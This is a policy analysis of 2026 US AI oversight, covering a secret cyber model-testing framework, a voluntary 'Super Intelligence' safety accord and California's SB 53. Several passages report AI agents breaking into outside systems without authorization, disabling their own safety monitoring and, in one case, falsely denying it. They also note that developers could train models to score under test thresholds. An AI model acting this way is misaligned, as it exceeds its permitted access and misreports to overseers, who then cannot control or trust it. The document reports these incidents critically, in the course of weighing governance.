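Around the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president, discussed such models with technology companies and trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was considering a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models deployed to federal, state and local governments. That plan concerned only government use of AI, while the executive order that officials drafted in May covered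 models that developers planned to sell to anyone.

The May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9 and GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, so a 90-day review could have lasted longer than a model remained its developer's best.

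Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 with technology executives present, but canceled a few hours beforehand. One source told Axios' *AI+ Government* that the president "just hates regulation" and that his AI adviser David Sacks "hated" the order too. Some technology executives also objected. These accounts are anonymous and don't establish which objection mattered most.

Trump signed a revised version 12 days later. BGR found two notable changes: the maximum access period was now 30 days, and officials had to consult the commerce secretary, whose department runs CAISI. BGR did not list voluntary participation as a change, so the draft was presumably voluntary too. If so, the strong objections to it suggest that some people expected companies to find a voluntary review hard to refuse.

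### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House order gave the secretaries of the treasury, defense and homeland security 60 days to set up the testing scheme. The defense secretary acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The homeland security secretary acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI had been testing frontier models by agreement since 2024.

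The officials' first task was to create a classified set of benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The order does not publicly define the term. Biden's reporting order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which any developer could check before training a model. Under Trump's order, a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

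A test of hacking ability measures danger more directly than the amount of computation does. It could identify a fairly small model that was unusually good at breaking into networks. But Trump's order addresses only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

The NSA director has the final say, but the order is slightly unclear about what the director decides. It directs officials to "determine the threshold" for covered models, and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. This could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has passed it, or both. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency, but does not need their agreement.

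The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Developers who take part give the government access "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners," so the access period can begin much earlier than 30 days before public release, the starting point news reports often give.

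Suppose a developer wants to launch a covered model on December 1 and give its partners access two weeks earlier. The partners would get the model on November 17, and the government could get it as early as October 18, or August 19 under the May draft. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer the government three days and still comply with the order.

As with CAISI's testing agreements, a developer could still release its model on schedule after a bad result.

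Early access for trusted partners is meant to give defenders a head start. A company that runs a power grid, for example, could use the model to find and fix flaws in its software before criminals use the same model to exploit them. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. But the order contains no criteria for choosing partners, even though early access to the best models could give a business an advantage over its competitors.

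Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This clause prevents officials from using section 3 as authority for a license, but it doesn't stop them from using powers they have under other laws. The order's general provisions also preserve the "authority granted by law" to each agency. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models.

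### Duties for officials and invitations to companies

All the instructions in the order are addressed to officials.

| Subject | What officials must do | What companies may do |
|---|---|---|
| Government networks | Make the defense of military, intelligence and civilian systems a priority within 30 days | No role |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Form it within 30 days and coordinate repairs | Join and share what they know |
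| Classified benchmarks | Create the tests and set the threshold within 60 days | See assessments "as appropriate" |
| Testing framework | Design it within 60 days | Ask whether a model is covered, give access, help choose partners |
| Grants and hiring | Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws, and recruit more cybersecurity specialists | Apply for any grants open to them |
| Crime | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | No new role; existing criminal law still applies |

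Trump did not cite a particular statute for the order, whereas Biden did when he required companies to report. The order therefore provides no penalty for a company that declines to take part.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short. It added that collecting sensitive model information in federal systems could attract attackers. The order provided no money beyond agencies' existing budgets.

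The clearinghouse shows that a voluntary program can still depend on Congress. The White House announced it as GOLD EAGLE on July 14, 12 days after the deadline. Companies that report software flaws to it appear to rely on a 2015 law that protects them from some lawsuits over sharing that information. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that wants the government to publish the testing framework, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that these protections lapsed for about six weeks in fall 2025 and would expire again on September 30, 2026, unless Congress extended them. A senior official said that without the extension, "this effort is fundamentally challenged."

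### The framework that companies saw in August

Officials negotiated the framework with companies during July. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave feedback on a draft. On August 3, a White House official said the framework had met its August 1 deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that the official gave no details of its contents.

The next day, the White House held staff-level meetings to show companies the result. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and several smaller companies among those attending. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google, but quotes a source as saying that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both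 accounts could be right, since there was more than one meeting.

Nolan reported that the companies at the White House agreed to the arrangement. It isn't clear what their agreement involved. No signed document or list of participants became public, and Forlini could not tell whether the companies had reviewed a final text or another draft. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the text, and a month later Axios reported that even the companies were essentially relying on memory.

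The publicly known terms come from people briefed on the meetings, who told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. They said the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. One source summarized the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean." A classified threshold could make the definition more precise, but only for developers that officials allow to see it.

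The framework reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that it does not restrict them after release. The order makes no exception for them. On August 5, The Daily Signal reported that officials had told companies they were considering including open models.

The exemption for open models is an odd gap, and it matters more for American models than for Chinese ones. Testing before release is especially useful for open models because a developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. Nolan pointed out that some of the models that worry Washington most are open releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But those companies would have little reason to join a voluntary American scheme, and CAISI can already download and test their models, as it did with DeepSeek's.

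During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models," without specifying whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a significant new restriction because companies use unreleased models for their own work. It could instead mean government employees, which would fit the order better because the order calls for protection against insiders when the government has access to a model.

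Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to finished. Evaluators would then test nearly the same model that customers would receive, but only after the developer had trained it and used it internally. In July, OpenAI agents that were still in internal testing broke into Hugging Face. A review shortly before release would not have prevented that break-in, and the framework reportedly has no process for companies to publicly report such incidents.

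It is also unclear how the NSA may use the models it receives. The order calls for limits on use and disclosure, but the NSA both looks for software flaws in foreign systems and helps protect American ones. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the best models "broadly available" to their staff. A developer would want to know whether the government could use a model in its own operations after receiving it for testing.

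### Attempts to see the text

The order requires officials to classify the benchmarks but doesn't require them to classify or publish the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Axios reported the next day that the White House did not plan to release the text, and the White House declined to comment. Semafor reported that officials nevertheless planned a public event later in August to promote the framework.

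On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four government offices for the framework's text, legal basis and terms, and the names of the participants. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or threshold. It sued on September 1, arguing that officials needed to release the records quickly because developers put out new models every few weeks or months.

The White House science office soon handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost everything was redacted. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, found little in them beyond confirmation that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had been involved.

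In an August letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it decides that a model is dangerous enough to restrict. They accepted that some of the answer might need to go in a classified annex. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026) still described it as unpublished on October 13 in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. The government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the national cyber director's office later declined to produce key documents. The government does not appear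 to have published the framework since.

Conner also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, that may help explain why Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving it to the British AI Security Institute.

### Evidence that companies use the scheme

The best-documented government reviews, including those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, took place in June and July, before the framework existed. Forlini added a third case, in which Google announced on July 21 that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before launch. These cases show that the leading developers were willing to cooperate, but not whether the finished framework changed what companies did.

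The return of Mythos 5 followed the order's pattern of giving trusted partners access first. Anthropic had shut off the model within 90 minutes in response to the Commerce Department's June 12 directive. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, access was initially restored only to "trusted partners" designated by government agencies. Neither the partners' names nor the selection criteria became public. Although the idea of trusted partners came from a voluntary scheme, Anthropic could not offer the model more widely until the government lifted its export controls.

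The launch of Mythos 5.1 on September 1 is the closest thing to evidence that the framework was used after August. American testers reportedly received the model before approved partners did, which is the sequence the order describes. But Anthropic also had an agreement with CAISI and had released earlier Mythos models to selected partners, so it might have done the same without the framework.

Delays are just as hard to attribute to the framework. OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 before the framework was ready, and it said it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's own standard. The published accounts don't describe any developer refusing a review under the framework, but a refusal might stay private because outsiders don't know which models are covered or which companies take part.

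### One agency with two jobs

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, criticized the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If a benchmark were badly designed, no outside expert could notice, and the NSA might ask a participating developer to submit a harmless model or might overlook a dangerous one.

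The order requires some cooperation between agencies, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is in a weak position to challenge the NSA. The Brennan Center reported that CISA had lost a third of its staff and almost every senior career official under Trump. The Senate had not confirmed anyone to lead it since he returned to office. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

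Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from among federally funded research centers. These nonprofits, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term work for the government and already have secure facilities and staff who understand AI and cybersecurity. Because they don't depend on AI companies for money, they would have no financial stake in whether a model is covered.

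Government officials would still make the final decision. Liu compared the arrangement to FedRAMP, a program in which outside assessors check cloud services before federal agencies use them. She also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. She acknowledged that adding an assessor would take time and money, but she thought both were manageable because the centers already work for the Defense Department.

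These centers would be more independent of AI companies than of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and is already a major customer of several. They could probably catch a badly designed test, but they would be less able to stop an official from ignoring an inconvenient result, especially if their findings stayed classified. A simpler improvement would be to publish the criteria for trusted partners, so that excluded organizations could see whether officials had treated them fairly.

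Others object to putting security agencies in charge at all. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned." Her bill would create a civilian-led framework. But the NSA has unusual expertise in hacking, and a civilian agency would need to hire similar experts or borrow them from the NSA.

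### Smaller developers and the cost of secrecy

Smaller developers have no reason to want a 30-day review of models that pose little danger, but they complain that the leading companies know the rules and they don't. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the process. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview.

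The exemption could help or hurt open-source developers. They can release models without waiting for the government, which might help them catch up with the leading developers. But hospitals and banks may prefer a closed model that the government has tested, even if an open one is just as safe. As far as is publicly known, the framework gives no company an official seal of approval, but customers might treat a completed review as one.

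Information about partners is also valuable. A cybersecurity company with early access to a covered model could find flaws in its customers' software weeks before its competitors. Protect Democracy argued that the competitors would not know why they had been excluded, and that independent software developers seemed to have no way to apply. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers." Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would make that claim easier to believe.

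There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. If the exact tests became public, a developer could train its model to score below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn which attacks worry American officials. Publishing details of how the government stores models might help thieves steal them. But these reasons do not apply to the deadline for a government reply, the rules on conflicts of interest or the qualifications of a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy research group, objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world."

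Speed is a better defense of how officials wrote the framework. They finished it in 60 days, while Biden's Commerce Department took 317 days just to propose its reporting rule. Public notice and comment would have made it very difficult to finish in 60 days. But the administration did take comments on a draft, and it could have published the finished text without delaying it.

### Voluntary on paper

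In a complaint brought by the law firm Kaplan Johnson Abate & Bird, Protect Democracy calls the administration's reviews "a secret de facto regulatory regime." Conner describes them as de facto licensing. So does Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group that usually opposes AI regulation, and he expects something "more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. The Cato Institute (2026) argued that secret testing was contrary to the rule of law.

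The evidence for this view comes mainly from June. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the commerce secretary then reportedly warned OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. By June 18, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) had described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions without clear rules. A developer reading the framework two months later would have known that declining a review might annoy officials who could restrict its exports. Officials can also pressure a company through its federal contracts.

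But the framework did not give officials those powers. The Commerce Department could use export controls before the order and could still use them if Trump revoked it. Companies also had their own reasons to cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to government testing in 2024, when neither faced such a threat, and they benefit if partners fix serious flaws before criminals can exploit them. No company is publicly known to have been penalized for refusing a review under the framework.

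The argument is therefore a convincing description of what Anthropic and OpenAI faced in the summer of 2026, but a much less convincing description of the order itself. The pressure also seems uneven, because a company that depends on foreign customers and government contracts has much more to lose than one whose open models are exempt.

If a developer feels unable to refuse, the lack of formal rules makes its position worse. An applicant for an ordinary license can usually read the criteria and challenge a refusal in court, but a developer under the framework may receive only a request for more time and never a formal refusal it could challenge. The order's no-rights clause would also prevent the developer from suing under the order if officials kept the model longer than 30 days.

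## The September 2026 accord and the order signed the same day

On September 29, 2026, about eight weeks after officials finished the unpublished testing framework, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence." The same day, he and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. The order was binding on officials but placed no requirements on developers. The accord had no legal force, but in it the companies promised to monitor their models during training, hire outside auditors and have a board committee follow up on the auditors' findings.

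### A binding order about a name

The order makes "Super Intelligence", or "SI" for short, the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The testing center's newest name also replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

The order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), is a routine use of a president's power over his own staff. But a president can't change the wording of existing laws, many of which refer to "artificial intelligence," so Trump called on Congress to write the new term into law (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He made no similar request about the safety promises, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposed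 federal legislation on AI.

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, explains that the new term "superintelligence" refers broadly to AI in the accord. This can mislead readers, because researchers normally use the word for a system far more capable than any human. The promises cover companies that train and deploy frontier models, so a company can't avoid the accord by arguing that its models are not yet superintelligent.

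### Who signed the accord

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the accord as two pages long, including a page of signatures. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," but Trump published it on Truth Social as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency story that follows the accord's text closely, lists the signatories as Trump, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. Brockman is OpenAI's president; its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the keynote at the company's developer conference that day. Later government statements list SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX owns xAI.

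Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the White House commitments in 2023, are not on the list. Trump's signature gave the accord more prominence but did not commit the government to anything, because all its promises are about what companies will do. No agency has to test a model, review an audit or keep a record of who complied.

### Agents in other people's systems

The accord followed a series of incidents involving AI agents, models that can carry out many steps on their own, such as browsing websites and running code. The best known was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then accessed outside systems without authorization. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. Mascellino linked these disclosures to the accord's language about models that hack or access systems in unintended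 ways.

In September, Nextgov, which covers federal technology, reported that OpenAI agents had also accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

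On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu and Duball both summarized the story. According to Duball, company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then took place without adequate security checks.

Several AI leaders, most prominently Amodei, had already called for slower development of frontier models, but the accord does not call for any company to slow down.

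### What each layer asks for

The accord consists mainly of four "layers of controls and audits." According to the news agency story, companies "must" put these in place, but according to Mascellino, they "should." The milder verb probably makes little difference, because the signers add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this."

Companies are to start with internal controls, monitoring what a model can do and its alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developer intends), both in training and after release. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. A company could demonstrate its monitoring with test results, monitoring records and a list of the alerts its staff had investigated. But the accord does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop training or hold back a release, whereas the Seoul commitments of 2024 at least required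 each company to choose one.

The accord's wording on internal controls says companies are to make sure that their models don't break into technical systems or enter them in ways that nobody intended. Taken literally, this means a single break-in would breach the accord, however good the company's controls were. A company would presumably reply that it had promised only to have sensible controls, and nobody has the job of deciding which reading is right.

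A company must also "empower" an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. It could show this with the team's budget, its reporting line and a log of problems found and fixed. The accord leaves open whether the team must be independent of the people who build and sell the models, and whether it can stop a training run. If the New York Times account is right, OpenAI had warnings in the months before its agents' break-ins, but nobody there could make executives act on them.

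The team will have to check the controls often, because agents can interfere with them. On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. According to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

Next, each company must work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and can choose either. An auditor usually examines whether a company follows its procedures, while an evaluator may attack the model directly to see what it will do. The company could show a signed contract and a finished report, but the accord does not specify who pays, how much access the outsider gets, how often the work takes place or whether anyone outside the company sees the result.

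The standard for the audit is a bigger weakness. The outside auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended," but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a developer plans to monitor 1 percent of its agents' sessions and does so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended, even if every break-in happens in the other 99 percent.

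Finally, an independent committee of the board must receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes any problems they find. A company could produce the committee's charter, the names of its members and its minutes. The accord does not define "independent" or give the committee power to block a release. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so directors who opposed him could lose their seats. OpenAI's board set up a safety committee in 2024, so this promise may require little new work there.

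The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. These meetings could gradually make the four layers more precise, but the companies will be writing the standards they must meet.

The signers said the layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. But a company could do everything on the list without publishing anything, so outsiders would have to trust its word that an auditor had been satisfied.

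### Three months to tell Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

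This case is a useful test of voluntary disclosure because the victim was a government, which had the right and the ability to investigate. A hospital or small business might have even less chance of learning what had happened. If OpenAI's staff noticed the breach in June, the company kept quiet for about three months, but if they discovered it much later while reviewing old records, the first failure was in its monitoring.

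The accord's internal controls might have helped with monitoring. A company that watches its agents closely during testing should notice sooner when one enters someone else's system, and may be able to stop it.

The accord would have done very little about a delay in reporting. Under its terms, information about a problem goes to the internal team, the auditor and the board committee, all of which work for the company or are paid by it, and the company does not promise to tell the victim, the government or the public. OpenAI could have had all four layers in place in June, followed them carefully and still told Australia in September.

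A company can privately warn the owner of an affected system even when it has reasons to delay a public announcement. It may need time to find out what its agent did, and announcing an unrepaired flaw could help criminals exploit it. A promise to warn the owner within, say, 72 hours would have been more useful to Australia than anything in the accord. The Paris Call, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed six weeks later, provides for alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadline.

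### What "morally binding" could mean

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing." He also compared the accord to a constitution, although no court can enforce the accord.

The phrase might simply be a kinder way of saying "not legally binding." Duball noted that nobody had announced any way to enforce the commitments. Newsweek's commentary, summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026), argued that morality was perhaps the last word one might associate with corporate boardrooms and a poor way to regulate such a dangerous technology.

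But the phrase could also refer to the personal pressure on the people who signed the accord. They signed in front of the president and the press, so the public knows whom to blame if a company breaks its word. That can influence a chief executive who cares about his reputation or needs the president's goodwill. The pressure is strongest when the breach is obvious to everyone. A company would be embarrassed if it hired no auditor, but hiring a lenient one might attract little notice.

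A moral obligation on a person also may not last as long as a duty on a company. If Brockman left OpenAI, his successor would inherit the company's contracts and legal duties, but might feel less bound by a promise that Brockman made. The text's reference to the commitments of "each of our companies" is an attempt to avoid this problem.

It also says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The signers could oppose every bill that Congress considered without contradicting this sentence. Basu called the reference to legislation and regulation vague but thought it preserved the possibility of a tougher federal system.

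The signers then state that they will carry out the controls and audits whether or not the government requires them. This makes the accord look more durable than the 2023 commitments, which companies intended to keep only until similar regulations came into force. The accord has no such end point, but it also has no minimum term, so a company could leave whenever it was willing to accept the criticism.

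### "A start"

The signers presented the accord as a first step. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start," that AI had "very real risks," and that ways of addressing them were still under discussion. Zuckerberg, who is not usually Amodei's ally on AI safety, said much the same: "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do."

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, posted that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety and credited Trump's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Sacks didn't rule out further steps, but he said nothing about what the government should do next. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

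Amodei could cite the four layers as a basis for later legal requirements, since it is easier to require audits by law if companies already have auditors. Sacks could cite the same layers as a reason not to pass such a law. The accord's text supports both readings, because its sentence about codification leaves room for a law, while its promise to act regardless makes one seem less urgent.

Huang presented safety as part of the business. "Safety is how trust is earned," he said, and described developers as "moving together as one." Companies lose customers when their agents attack strangers, so commercial interest may well produce some of the promised controls. That incentive is weaker when a competitor is about to release a better model and the people at risk are not customers.

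Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm to Americans. His objection concerns who pays for that harm. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital bears much of the cost unless a court can make the developer reimburse it.

Existing law may already make AI developers liable for break-ins by their agents. Duball described a class-action suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which alleges a violation of California's computer-crime law. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't escape liability by showing that its agents acted on their own. Anthropic warned investors in its stock-offering documents about "significant and unpredictable legal claims." A company facing damages for break-ins would have a much better reason to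 maintain its internal controls than one facing only embarrassment.

Trump seemed to have a different danger in mind. He said models would be used for good and that "when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them," and he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Those agencies can pursue a person who uses AI to commit a crime. In the incidents that led to the accord, however, the agents' own developers were testing or using them, and no outside criminal was directing them.

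### The bill that did not pass

Congress could have made promises like these mandatory, but it was not close to doing so. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass an AI safety bill in the Senate, but a Republican objection blocked it. Belmore (2026) reported this on October 1, two days after the signing, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. If one does, the sponsor can still seek an ordinary vote, though that takes longer and usually requires 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The objection to Warner's bill therefore does not show that most senators opposed it.

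Separate bipartisan talks were also going badly. On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive."

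Newsweek was more optimistic, reporting that competition with China was producing an unusually broad consensus in Congress on AI legislation. But legislators can agree that AI matters and that China is a rival without agreeing on what a developer must do before releasing a model.

A statute could have covered companies that stayed out of the accord, such as Microsoft and Amazon, and given an agency access to the audits. The accord may have reduced the pressure for such a law, but the Senate talks had already stalled by the morning of the signing.

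### The first deadlines

The September text contained no dates. On December 3, 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies, and they agreed on some dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments from a White House statement published that evening.

| Deadline | What each company promised | What remains open |
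|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must finish, and who will see it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far ahead the timeline may run |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Whether the companies share a standard or each write their own |
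| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What the committee must do if it finds a breach |

The dates make the accord easier to check. Before December, a company that had done nothing could say it was still working on its plans. Now a reporter can ask on January 1 who its auditor is, and even a refusal to answer would be informative.

The order of the deadlines is awkward, though. Companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. The board committees should meet by the day the standards are due, so at their first meetings they may have documents to review but little evidence of how the controls work. An auditor hired on December 31 could begin by examining the existing controls. As Stan pointed out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

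Some of the promises are also worded more weakly than others. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signers "committed to having in place" the minimum standards, but they "will aim to have" their board committees meet. A company that holds its first committee meeting in March could therefore say that it had aimed for January.

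These dates are still the clearest evidence that the accord might change what companies do. Officials revisited the accord after about two months and got more precise promises, which the Trump administration does not appear to have attempted with the 2023 commitments. But a company could meet most of the deadlines by relabeling a safety team, outside evaluators and a board committee that it already had.

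### What the task force can do about a missed date

The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, is a body of the administration, not a regulator set up by Congress. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, who became the Pentagon's head of research and engineering in 2025; Scott Kupor, who took over the federal personnel office that year; and Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

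A group like this can call meetings, coordinate agencies and publish what companies tell it, but it can't create a legal duty for a company without a statute. The companies' agreement on dates doesn't create one either, since the pledges remain voluntary, according to Stan. The White House has not announced a penalty for missing a deadline.

A company without an auditor on January 1 would therefore not break any law just by missing the date. The task force could ask for an explanation, and the president could criticize the company in public. Anything stronger would require powers that officials hold outside the task force. The Commerce Department could use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June, but it would need a national security reason, and a late audit is a weak reason. The Pentagon can decide which companies' models to buy. The Federal Trade Commission, which was already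 investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, might ask whether a company had misled its customers by announcing safeguards it did not have.

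## State and European laws that turn company promises into duties

Several legislatures have gone further than the September 2026 accord. They require each large developer to publish a safety framework and penalize the company if it doesn't follow that framework, but they don't decide what makes a model safe.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before the model is released. Under a law of this kind, the state can seek a fine by proving that the framework promised the test and that the company released a model without it, and doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous.

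Laws that hold companies to their own promises work best when the promises are precise, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. A court would struggle, for example, to decide whether OpenAI had broken its rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The decision would be much easier if OpenAI had promised that its models would refuse at least 90 percent of requests in a particular jailbreak test.

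In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the approach as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing quickly. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions and then checks their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Not all of the Carnegie report's contributors are disinterested, because one writer has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

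### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer," meaning one that has trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Biden's reporting order used the same threshold, but California also counts the computation a developer later uses to modify the model.

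Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a qualifying model must still publish a basic report and tell the state about serious incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

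The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. The law does not set a minimum standard for any of them, so a company that rarely uses outside assessors could probably comply by saying so.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A company may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

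Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. Officials could learn from them about models that a company never releases, which the White House commitments of 2023 did not cover.

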